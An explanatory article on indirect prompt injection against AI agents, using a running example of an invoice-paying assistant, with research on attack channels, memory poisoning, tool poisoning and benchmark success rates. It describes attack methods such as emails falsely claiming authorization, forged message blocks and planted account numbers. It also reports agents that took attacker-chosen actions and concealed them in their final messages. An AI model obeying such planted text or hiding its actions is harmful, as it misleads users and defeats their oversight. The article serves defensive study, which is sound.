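# Runtime risk from external content and tool use in AI agents

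## What happens while an agent works, and where does risk enter?

An AI agent is a language model (a system that produces text in response to text) that a program runs in a loop until a task is done. On each pass, the model picks an action, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model. Agents write software, browse the web, answer email and buy things. The term has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, applies it to any system that uses outside tools to pursue a goal for a user.

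An agent reads emails, web pages and files that its user did not write and may never look at, and it can act on the user's accounts. A misleading sentence in any of these can lead the agent to take a wrong action on those accounts during a task the user assigned in good faith.

### Ten steps to a payment

Suppose a company connects an AI office assistant to a mailbox, a shared drive and a bank account. A manager types, "Pay this month's invoice from the packaging supplier if it matches the contract."

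The harness, which is the ordinary program around the model, starts by assembling the context, meaning everything the model can see at one step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the context in OpenAI's coding agent as a list of items. Each item has a role that sets how much weight it should have, with system first, then developer, user and assistant. The harness also includes descriptions of the available tools. For the invoice assistant, the context holds the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the mail, drive and bank tools, and the manager's sentence. It does not yet contain anything from the supplier.

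The model then produces either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request containing the name of a function and the arguments to run it with. The model cannot open a mailbox by itself, so the harness reads the request, attaches a credential (a token or key that lets the tool act on an account) and runs it. The mail server checks that the token is valid and covers the operation, but it cannot check why the operation was requested. The harness adds whatever comes back, called the tool result, to the end of the context and queries the model again.

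Bolin gives a mild example in which a user asks for a diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The model's first tool call prints that file, and the file's whole text becomes part of the next input. The model therefore reads text from whoever wrote the README before it takes its next action.

In one possible run, the assistant searches the mailbox for the supplier's name (step 1), opens the newest message (2) and reads the attached invoice (3). The invoice includes a revised price, so the assistant searches for an earlier email about prices (4) and opens it (5). It looks for the contract on the shared drive (6), reads it (7) and reads an amendment that someone filed beside it (8). It then retrieves the supplier's saved details from the bank tool (9) and proposes a payment (10).

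The context on which step ten depends did not exist when the manager pressed enter. Parts of it sat in files that the manager had not opened, the model wrote other parts along the way, and a message could have arrived in the meantime. *AgentVisor* (2026), a paper on defending agents, puts this compactly. In slightly simplified notation, the action at step *t* is

*T*ₜ = *A*(*S*, *U*, *H*ₜ₋₁, *C*ₜ)

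where *A* is the agent, *S* the system instructions, *U* the user's request, *H* the history of earlier steps and *C* the content retrieved from outside. The developer and the user fix *S* and *U* before the run begins. The other two terms fill up during it, and nobody has reviewed them in advance.

Text that an agent reads also stays in its context. Bolin points out that each new input begins with the whole of the previous one, so a sentence from the invoice at step three is still there at step ten. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls, and when the context grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. The text that changes an action may therefore have entered the context many steps earlier. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak* describes a case from OpenAI's testing in which an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox.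 The agent came across the email while drafting an out-of-office notice and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. In the invoice case, that message might be "I have scheduled the payment", and by then the bank has the order. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, observe that users tend to see only the final response, since the log of tool calls is usually too long to check. A compromised agent can therefore carry out a harmful action and then send a final message that mentions nothing unusual.

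### What the assistant touches

Each of the three connections brings text in and lets actions out.

| Connection | External content it brings in | Credential | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | The invoice and its covering email; any other message a search turns up, from anyone who knows the address | Token to read and send mail | The assistant sends the contract or bank details to an outsider, or buries a message the manager needed |
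| Shared drive | The contract, which the supplier may have drafted; amendments and comments from anyone with editing rights | Token to read and edit files | It checks the invoice against the wrong version, or changes the contract |
| Bank | Payee names and the reference lines that other people typed on past payments | Token to view the account and schedule payments | It pays the wrong account, the wrong amount, or the same invoice twice |

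External content is any text or image in the agent's context that neither the developer nor the user created. Even a contract that the company signed and trusts is external content. It becomes untrusted content if an outsider could have influenced it, which is hard to rule out when the file is on a drive with many editors.

The third column lists more access than the job requires. An agent doesn't need to send mail or edit files to pay an invoice, and this extra access strongly affects how much harm it can do if something goes wrong. Some of the harms in the last column don't involve money leaving the account. In one scenario that Dziemian and colleagues built, a planted email gets an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

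### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is the general term for attacks delivered through text that a language model reads. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types a request meant to override the developer's rules. In indirect injection, a third party places text in external content, and an agent that reads it does something its user did not ask for. In the notation above, direct injection alters *U* and indirect injection alters *C*. Usage varies a little, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses "prompt injection" only for the indirect kind.

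Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, and the programmer Simon Willison credits them with coining the term. They wrote that people had previously assumed that the person attacking a model was the person typing to it. They argued that the line between data and instructions blurs once an application fetches documents for a model to read, and they compared processing a fetched page to running a stranger's code.

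To test whether planted text could control an assistant, researchers built a chat application on OpenAI's models with tools for searching, fetching web addresses, reading and sending email, consulting an address book and storing notes. In one demonstration, an incoming email caused the assistant to look up the user's contacts and forward the same email to them, where other assistants might read it. In another, the assistant saved part of the planted text in its notes and came under its influence again in a new session. The researchers also tried Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which acted on web page text that was invisible to human visitors. Bing Chat's filter stopped some requests when a user typed them but let them through when they were inside a web page.

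These demonstrations, which used content the researchers had prepared, showed that such attacks were possible but not how often they would happen. In one, planted comments steered a code-completion tool in small examples but lost much of their effect inside larger programs. The basic observation has held up better than the particular attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) still traces the weakness to applications that combine developers' instructions and third-party data in one stretch of natural language, without a reliable way to keep them separate.

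It is sensible to count a false account number on an invoice as an injection, although definitions that refer to embedded *instructions* seem to exclude it because the number is not a command. The assistant has to get the account number from somewhere, so an outsider who swaps the digits can receive a payment that the manager never intended. The manager loses the same money whether the attacker uses a command or a false value. *CounterSteer* (2026), a paper on suppressing such attacks inside the model, distinguishes two outcomes and counts both as compromise. In a tool hijack, the agent calls a tool of the attacker's choosing. In parameter manipulation, it calls the right tool with a wrong value in one of the arguments, which is how a payment to the wrong account appears from the harness. A defence that searches for commands will not find one in the false number.

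### Who the parties are

The developer builds the model or the harness and writes the standing instructions. The user sets the task and lends the credentials. Everyone else who can get text into the context is an outsider. (The Frontier Model Forum divides the first group further, into model developers, the companies that deploy agents, and suppliers of tools and harnesses, because each controls different safeguards.)

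In the invoice case, the outsider might be a stranger who has the company's email address, a thief who has taken over the supplier's mailbox, or the supplier itself. The supplier is entitled to state what it charges, and the assistant can't do its job if it ignores that figure, but the supplier has no authority to direct the assistant. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines indirect injection by this mismatch: text influences a system's behaviour although its source has no legitimate authority over the system. Developers try to train models to make this distinction. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to rank system instructions above the developer's, the developer's above the user's, and text from tools last. A ranking like this can determine which instruction the model follows, but not whether the account number on the invoice is correct.

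An outsider can attack an agent by planting text where the agent may read it, without access to the conversation between user and agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents, database records and responses from online services as places where such text can be planted. Researchers usually also specify what the attacker cannot do. In *CounterSteer*, the attacker cannot tamper with the system instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions or the computers that run the model. *AgentSecBench* (2026) makes nearly the same assumptions and adds that the model need not be malicious for the attack to work.

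Real situations differ from this picture in both directions. Contestants in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact tool call they had to provoke. A stranger writing to the company's mailbox would have neither advantage, but could write more than once, while the contestants had a single turn. Text that a user copies from a website and pastes into a request also falls outside the usual boundary. Greshake and colleagues listed this as a delivery route, and the text reaches the model in the user's own turn, with the user's authority. A compromised tool falls outside the boundary too. The Frontier Model Forum treats it as two dangers, since it can run hostile code and feed hostile text to the model.

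### Two quantities

How much should the company worry? The answer depends on two things that are easy to run together: the chance that the assistant's behaviour departs from what the manager intended, and the harm that the departure can do. For each possible departure *d*,

expected harm = Σ P(*d*) × H(*d*)

where P is the probability of that departure, H is its cost, and the sum runs over all of them. Some made-up figures show why the split is useful. Suppose one invoice in ten thousand leads to a payment into the wrong account, and the bank tool will send up to €50,000. The expected loss is €5 an invoice. Halving the error rate brings it to €2.50. Leaving the error rate alone and capping payments at €500 brings it to five cents.

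In practice, a cap of €500 would also stop the company from paying most of its suppliers. The two factors are also not independent when there is an attacker, because attackers choose departures for what they yield. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for these attacks, includes a group-chat request for an agent to transfer cryptocurrency to the attacker's wallet. An attacker would have little reason to send that request to an agent that has no wallet.

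OpenAI describes the same split in agents using two older terms from security engineering, source and sink. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous under that influence. In the invoice case, the sources include the supplier's email and the comment thread on the contract, and the sinks include the payment function and the ability to send email. Some sinks look harmless. Greshake and colleagues noted that fetching a web page can leak private data, because the request itself reaches whoever runs the page.

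Since the attacker needs both, a control can act on either. The company could lower the chance of a departure by letting the assistant open mail only from known senders, or by using a model that is better at ignoring planted text. It could instead restrict payments to accounts that a person has already approved. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some callers to lie and some lies to succeed, so it trains the worker and also limits refunds in software that the worker cannot change. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an injection that achieves little in a tightly confined agent could leak data or alter systems in one with broad access to files and stored credentials.

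The assistant can depart from the manager's intention even without an attacker. For example, the supplier might send a reminder with the invoice attached again, and the assistant might mistake it for a new bill and try to pay it. A filter for planted instructions wouldn't catch this, because every sender is genuine and no text is hostile. A bank tool that refuses to pay the same invoice number twice would stop the payment, whether a bookkeeper or a thief sent the second copy.

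## Why does text that an agent only reads change what it does?

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the manager's request and the supplier's email as one sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. It computes what should come next from that whole sequence, so the email can affect the model's output, which in an agent may be a payment. The model has no protected place for its rules, whereas a bank tool that refuses to pay an invoice twice applies a rule in its code, which the supplier's email can't alter.

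In its first stage of training, a model learns only to continue text. Given "What is 1+1?", it might continue with "What is 2+2?", an example from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). Developers then train it to respond to requests, which makes it useful as an assistant. They also train it to give text from tools the lowest priority, using tags to mark the role of each stretch of text. But the tags are tokens too, and the model has to learn what they mean from examples. An instruction in the supplier's email looks much like the instructions the model was trained to follow. Only the tag marks it as someone else's, and the model may not give the tag enough weight.

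### The comparison with SQL injection

Databases had a similar problem. Many older websites looked up a customer by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a command in SQL, the language most databases use. A visitor who typed characters that ended the name and began a new command could get the database to run it. Parameterised queries fixed this. The developer sends the command with an empty slot, and the database works out the command's structure before the visitor's text goes into the slot. The database can store that text or compare it with other text but will never run it.

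In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, warns against expecting the fix for SQL injection to work for language models. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. In one of David C's examples, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. Engineers can train the model to ignore such lines, mark the CV as data or scan it for suspicious phrases. David C argues that these measures all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make, so prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection.

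*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to SQL's formal grammar, which lets a parser tell where code stops and data starts. English has no equivalent. For example, "Please pay the balance to the account below" is the same sentence whether the manager or the supplier writes it.

David C proposes thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The stranger who emails the company has no access to its bank account, but the assistant does. Engineers can make an ordinary program check who it is acting for, but a model would have to make that check by reading the same mixed text that confused it. The NCSC therefore advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and considering not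 using a language model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable.

This argument is based on how current models work, and David C says only that a complete fix may be out of reach. The argument also leaves open how well a model might learn the distinction in practice.

### How models represent who is speaking

Researchers have begun to look for that distinction inside models. Ye and colleagues wrapped copies of the same passages of ordinary web text in the tags for five different roles, then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to identify the tags from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then put real users' messages inside tool tags, which is how an attacker's request reaches an agent from a web page. Across four models, the probe still gave a 76–88% probability that the messages came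 from the user, and never more than 20% that they came from a tool. The way the messages sounded therefore affected the result more than their tags did.

This confusion correlated with the agent's behaviour. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the researchers kept the harmful command the same and varied the text around it. The agent complied in 2% of attempts where the command registered least as the user's, and in 70% where it registered most. Another test gives stronger evidence that the confusion affects behaviour. The researchers wrote text that imitated a model's own reasoning, then reworded it to remove the style but keep the argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. They tested small to medium-sized models and left larger ones to future work.

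Ye and colleagues conclude that models fail to perceive where text comes from, but other work suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection, whether or not the agent obeyed it. They tested eight models with public weights, including one with 2.8 trillion parameters, on attacks and tasks that the probes had not seen in training. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the best probes scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Models with a strong signal still sometimes did what the attacker wanted. Dong and colleagues describe this as a gap between knowledge and action, although "knowledge" may overstate the finding, because a probe can extract information that the model doesn't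 use.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, examined where in the model the gap might lie. They gave two small models pairs of prompts containing the same command, such as a sum to calculate. One prompt asked the model to execute the command, and the other asked it to summarise a note that contained it. A probe could tell the two apart even when the researchers reversed the formatting cues it might have relied on. They then edited one model's internal state along the direction that separates instructions from data, and recorded which tool it chose. A model processes its input through a stack of layers. Edits in the earlier layers they tried never changed the choice, although the probe could already distinguish instructions from data there. Edits a few layers later changed it in 82–98% of cases. The experiment used artificially edited states and tested only a choice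 between a weather tool and a calculator, which is very different from an action such as paying an invoice.

A model holds some trace of the difference between the supplier's words and the manager's, and developers may be able to build detectors on it. But the trace doesn't reliably determine what the model does next.

### Four ways to change the payment

An outsider could use the supplier's email to influence the payment in several ways, and they call for different defences.

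An explicit command is the crudest. A line in the email tells the assistant to forward the contract to an outside address, and the assistant forwards it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe this with a formula. In simplified notation, let *M* be the model, *I* its instructions, *R* the data that tools themselves generate, *X* the text that an outsider can write, and *a* what the attacker adds to it. A command succeeds when

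*M*(*I*, *R*, *X* + *a*) ≈ *M*(*I* + *a*, *R*, *X*)

so the model behaves almost as though the attacker's text had been among its instructions. OpenAI recalls that early attacks needed no more than an instruction to visiting AI agents on a Wikipedia page, and reports that models have since become less vulnerable to this.

A plausible request has no obvious signs of an attack. An email from a supplier might say that, as agreed with the finance department, the assistant should reply with a copy of the current contract so that the supplier can update its records. Companies get messages like this every day, and some are legitimate.

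OpenAI published an example of an attack email that outside researchers had reported to it in 2025. The email posed as a follow-up to a meeting about a restructuring and listed some ordinary office chores. It then claimed that the reader's assistant had full authorization to handle employee profiles, and asked the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to what it called a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time. That figure applies only to this email and one user request, which told ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that might bear on a new employee process. The attack might have worked less often with a narrower request that didn't invite the assistant to follow leads. OpenAI also argues that a filter for such messages must do something close to lie detection, often without the context it would need.

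In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) generated 4,200 pairs of professional emails that differed in one clause, which either claimed that the assistant already had authority to act or made a neutral request. Two detectors from Meta did little better than guessing at telling the versions apart. That isn't surprising, since the detectors saw only the email, and whether the claim was true depended on what the user had authorized.

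In their tests, an assistant built on a Llama model sent a reply in 54% of cases with the false claim and 50% without it, even though the user had asked only for a summary. The false claim added little because the assistant already complied too readily with requests from anyone.

False data, such as the changed account number on the invoice, contains no request. *Attacks by Content* (2025) gives this kind of attack its name and warns that online misinformation could mislead agents in the same way.

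Choi and colleagues studied a subtler version, in which the false data concerns where other data came from. A mail tool returns each message as a block of text with labelled fields. The mail service fills in the sender's address, while whoever wrote the message controls its body. An attacker can lay out part of the body so that it resembles a second message, and the model may then see an approval from the finance director where the mail server has only one email from a stranger. In the same notation, the attack succeeds when

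*M*(*I*, *R*, *X* + *a*) ≈ *M*(*I*, *R* + *a*, *X*)

so the attacker's text ends up among the facts that the assistant trusts. The contrast with SQL is instructive here. A parser accepts only exact punctuation, so an attack on a database has to match its syntax perfectly. A model reads approximately, and Choi and colleagues found that it sometimes accepted imitations that any parser would have rejected. Defences that reduced injected commands to almost nothing still let through up to half of these attacks.

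The other three often lead the agent to call the right tool with a wrong parameter. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, call this parameter poisoning. The manager asked for a payment and the assistant schedules one, so a system that monitors for unexpected actions detects no problem.

Changed values are also a normal part of the job. In the invoice case the price really did change, and the assistant was right to look for the reason. Wang and colleagues therefore ask whether a source has the authority to settle a particular fact in a particular task. They write this as *A*(*r*, *f*), which is 1 if source *r* may determine fact *f* for the current task and 0 if it may not. For the manager's request:

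| Fact the payment needs | Supplier's invoice | Signed contract | Saved payee record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Amount | 1, if the contract supports it | 1 | 0 |
| Account to pay | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The entries would change with the task. If the manager had asked which account number appears on the invoice, the invoice would be the right place to look. Trusting a document as a whole is too coarse, because the same page can be a proper source for one argument of the payment and an improper source for the next. In scenarios that Wang and colleagues built for their tests, one model without a defence used the attacker's value in 93% of cases and another in 58%.

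If engineers found an equivalent of the parameterised query, so that a model never mistook data for an instruction, explicit commands in the supplier's email would stop working. The false account number would still work, because the assistant was always meant to treat it as data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls for research on separating instructions from data, but also concludes that harmful data could still reach the agent's actions through the arguments of its tool calls.

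### Where the text comes in

Email is one channel among several. A web page on a reputable site can contain reviews and comments from anyone, and Choi and colleagues showed that text posted on a page could make a browsing agent click on something the attacker chose. A coding agent reads a repository's instructions for newcomers, bug reports and comments to do its work. It also reads the errors it gets when it runs something. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *CARI* that agents followed identical text far more often when it arrived as an error in response to their own action than when it was in a file.

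Words in images can also change what an agent does. An agent that operates a computer by taking screenshots reads the words in them, including words that a stranger put on the page. If the supplier sends the invoice as a scan, the agent reads the account number from an image. The probing experiments described earlier used text, so it is unclear whether models confuse the source of words in images as much.

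People write most emails and web pages to inform a reader, but tool descriptions, skill files and messages from other agents are meant to direct an agent, so an instruction in one of them is not a warning sign.

A tool's supplier writes the description that the harness puts into the context. Suppose the company adds a currency converter from an outside developer. Its description could include instructions for filling in payments, and the assistant would read them while handling the packaging invoice, even if it never converted any currency. Researchers call this kind of attack tool poisoning. It has become a practical concern with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets agents discover and use tools from many suppliers.

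A skill file adds a capability to an agent through written instructions, often with scripts attached. One for paying invoices might tell the agent to check the contract, find the payee and schedule the payment. A malicious version would add one more step in the same tone. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGuard*, note that nobody can identify such a step without considering the user's goal, because the rest of the file is instructions too. The five models they tested resisted at least 93% of attacks through web and local content, but on average only 57–76% of those in three tests of tools and skill files. The tests used different attacks, so some of that gap may come from differences in difficulty. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a coding agent, which was generally steered more strongly by text in channels meant for instructions than by material it came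 across while working.

Messages from other agents are harder still to classify. The supplier's billing agent, for example, might ask the company's assistant for a purchase order number. The assistant has to act on some of these messages for the connection to be useful. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that other parties, memory and skills are sources of instructions by design, and that a defence that strips instructions from them would break the work it is supposed to protect.

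### Text that outlasts the session

An agent's context disappears when a task ends, but many agents have a long-term memory where they can save notes in one session and read them in another. Saving a note is a tool call like any other, so text that can change a payment can also change what the agent remembers.

In March, a stranger writes in a false email that the packaging supplier has moved to a new bank, and the assistant saves the note "Packaging supplier, new account number, confirmed." In April, a genuine invoice arrives, and the assistant pays it using the account number in its notes. Scanning April's email would find nothing wrong, because April's context contains only a real invoice and the assistant's own note, which doesn't record that the information came from a stranger. Researchers call this memory poisoning. An early case occurred in Greshake and colleagues' tests, where an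 assistant saved planted text. A change to a skill file or to the agent's configuration can last in the same way.

If the company switched memory off, the agent would lose the protection that past interactions provide. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave three leading models a loosely worded delegation, followed by a request that went beyond it. Without any history, the models carried out 30–36% of these requests. When they had first seen some legitimate requests from the same person, the figure fell to 7% for one model and about 24% for the other two, because the history indicated what the user normally allowed. An outsider able to shape that history could gradually change what the agent treats as normal.

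A fix for one channel may not protect memory. Yu and colleagues reduced attacks by editing a model's internal state, but edits that worked for one channel transferred poorly to others in tests that included poisoned memory.

### Is the flaw structural?

Many security researchers describe prompt injection as structural, meaning that it follows from how language models are built and that better training alone won't remove it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof of one version of this claim. They argue that no mechanism inside a model of the usual design can guarantee that its decisions about tools depend on what untrusted text means and never on how it is encoded. With such a guarantee, a meaningless string at the end of an email could not change the model's decision.

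Part of the argument concerns telling trusted text from untrusted text by its internal representation. If both are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

*P* = ½(1 − *TV*)

where *TV* is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all, so the error disappears only when there is no overlap. At the point of entry there is always some, because the word "please" has the same representation whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, where each word's representation also reflects its surroundings, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and don't prove one. They add that training covers a finite number of examples, while the ways of encoding a message are unlimited.

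The formula also shows that the result is modest. With a distance of 0.998, the lowest possible error is one in a thousand. That rules out a guarantee, but an error rate that low would still be a large improvement on most systems. Pant and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't make all defences equally weak.

The proof also doesn't cover designs in which a model processes trusted and untrusted text separately and lets them interact only through a narrow interface, or in which a program outside the model decides which tool calls to allow. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* concludes that the separation has to be outside the model, but the theorem doesn't support that because it doesn't rule out a model with a different architecture. The theorem also doesn't apply to a bank tool that pays only approved accounts.

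Even a model with the property that Pant and colleagues want could pay the thief. An invoice with a different account number means something different, so the property allows the model to respond to the change. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make a separate argument that covers this case. Suppose an email says that the finance director has approved a new account. The claim may be true, or a thief may have made it up. If the assistant can see no difference between the two cases, it must pay the new account with the same probability *p* in both. It then pays the thief with probability *p* and refuses a legitimate change with probability 1 − *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, so training cannot reduce both.

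The argument holds only while the two worlds look the same to the assistant. A phone call to the finance director or a signature it could verify would let it tell them apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show how often an agent will face two situations it cannot distinguish. They expect this to happen more often as agents work with less supervision, which is plausible but only a forecast.

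A given attack may still fail. OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's own emails succeeded less than 1% of the time against one assistant. After an automated attacker began revising the emails, 97% of scenarios ended in a success. An attack also has to reach the agent during a relevant task.

A low success rate does not guarantee safety when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each email had a 1% chance of diverting a payment, and the attempts were independent, a thief who sent a hundred emails would have a 63% chance of diverting at least one payment.

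## How often do attacks through external content succeed?

The 63% figure for a hundred emails assumes a 1% success rate and independent attempts. Researchers have measured success rates for single attempts across many models and tasks. Their results suggest that independence is usually a poor assumption, because successes tend to cluster in a few scenarios.

### How testers measure success

To test the invoice assistant, a researcher would build a simulated mailbox, drive and bank, put an attacker's text in the supplier's email, and decide which action counts as a successful attack, such as a payment to a particular account. She would then give the agent the manager's request. When the run ends, a program checks the log of tool calls, or the state of the simulated bank, for that action. It ignores the agent's final message, since a compromised agent may report that everything went well.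 The attack success rate is the fraction of attempts that succeed.

AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, became the usual model for such tests. It has 97 tasks in simulated workplace, messaging, banking and travel applications. Pairing these tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 security cases, and code checks the applications after each run. The results include the share of cases in which the attacker's goal was achieved and the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed, called its utility. An agent that refused to open any email would rarely carry out an attacker's goal, but it would also fail many legitimate tasks.

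Researchers can add new attacks to AgentDojo, but comparisons between models have often reused its original attacks, which are fixed texts from 2024. Developers have since trained their models to resist similar text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that Claude models have saturated most public benchmarks, meaning that they score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two of the company's older tests for the same reason.

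A near-zero attack success rate on a fixed set of texts shows only that a model resists those texts. An attacker who sees them fail will write different ones, and Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapted this way have beaten defences with a reported attack success rate of zero. Newer tests therefore use people, or programs that learn, to write the attacks.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

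In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, people wrote the attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, ran it over three weeks with sponsorship from the UK's AI Security Institute and several developers. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. The agent used tools for jobs such as shopping or banking in 18 of them, worked on software in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots in eight. Each scenario specified a user's task, a place where the attacker could put text, and a harmful action related to the task. For example, an agent fixing a bug might add a backdoor to the program. The relation matters because an agent might easily notice an unrelated request.

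Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded most often in tool-use scenarios (4.8%), followed by computer use (3.1%) and coding (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding rate may have been lower because those scenarios used real transcripts, which might resemble the data in the models' safety training.

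These rates count an attack only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it. In most scenarios, a program checked for the harmful tool call, and a second judge scored whether the agent's final message concealed what had happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and the judge found that its final message concealed the action in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5% rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1–3% of attempts. In the invoice case, the company loses the payment even if the assistant mentions the transfer afterwards, so the relevant figures are the higher ones, which count all harmful actions.

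The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and submit the attack for judgement only if the response looked promising. They made 67,634 submissions. The 8,648 successes are 12.8% of these submissions but 3.2% of all attempts. Dziemian and colleagues report successes as a share of all attempts.

The paper describes its results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, since contestants knew more about the target than most real attackers would. This holds for an attacker of average skill, but a skilled attacker with the same information could probably beat the average, because the averages include attempts by beginners and a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the models did not become harder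 to attack as the competition went on.

### Attacks that work on more than one model

Someone who plants text on a web page may not know which model will read it. To test whether attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful ones against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model from Alibaba, never worked on Opus 4.5, although 25–64% of them worked on other vulnerable models.

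The researchers infer that an attack that overcomes good safety training exploits a weakness in how models in general follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that only strong attacks succeed against a difficult target, and those will also work on easier targets. Contestants could also adapt an idea from one model to the next, which would make attacks appear to transfer more than they do.

One attack template suggests that different models share a weakness. It presented the task as a simulation and, with only small changes in wording, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. All 63 versions came from one contestant. This is the more worrying result for defenders, because one person could reuse a good idea against many companies' agents. However, when the researchers reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed.

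### One attempt and fifteen attempts

Gray Swan has since built a harder benchmark with the UK institute, its US counterpart and several developers. It has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which its builders selected because they worked on several models. Anthropic published results for one attempt and for up to 15 attempts. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

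1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The last column below applies this formula to the single-attempt rates.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | about 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | about 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% | about 38% |

Repeated attempts help the attacker less than the formula predicts because scenarios differ in difficulty. If *p*ₛ is the success rate of a single attempt in scenario *s*, the overall success rate within *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ₛ)ᵏ over all scenarios. This is lower than the result of applying the formula to the average *p*ₛ, unless *p*ₛ is the same in every scenario.

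A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose attacks succeed in 14.5% of attempts in six of the 28 scenarios and never succeed in the other 22. The average success rate for one attempt is then 3.1%, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Within 15 attempts, the average rises to about 19%, close to the 20% that Anthropic measured. Further attempts could raise it to at most 21%, because the attacker would already have succeeded in nearly every scenario where success is possible.

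An older result shows the same pattern over more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates against that model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. If the attempts were independent, the rates would have been about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

An average rate is therefore a poor guide for the company with the invoice assistant. In the made-up example, a thief who sends 15 emails has about a 90% chance of succeeding if paying invoices is one of the six weak scenarios, and no chance if it is one of the other 22. The company would have to test its own assistant on paying invoices to find out which applies.

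Newer results come from a larger version of the benchmark, with 1,810 attacks. OpenAI reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate was 20.0% in Anthropic's table, so the larger set is probably harder, and Astra's 8.5% should not be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. Also in September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) takes Opus 5's figures as a sign that models are improving on specific cases, although he thinks general prevention is impossible.

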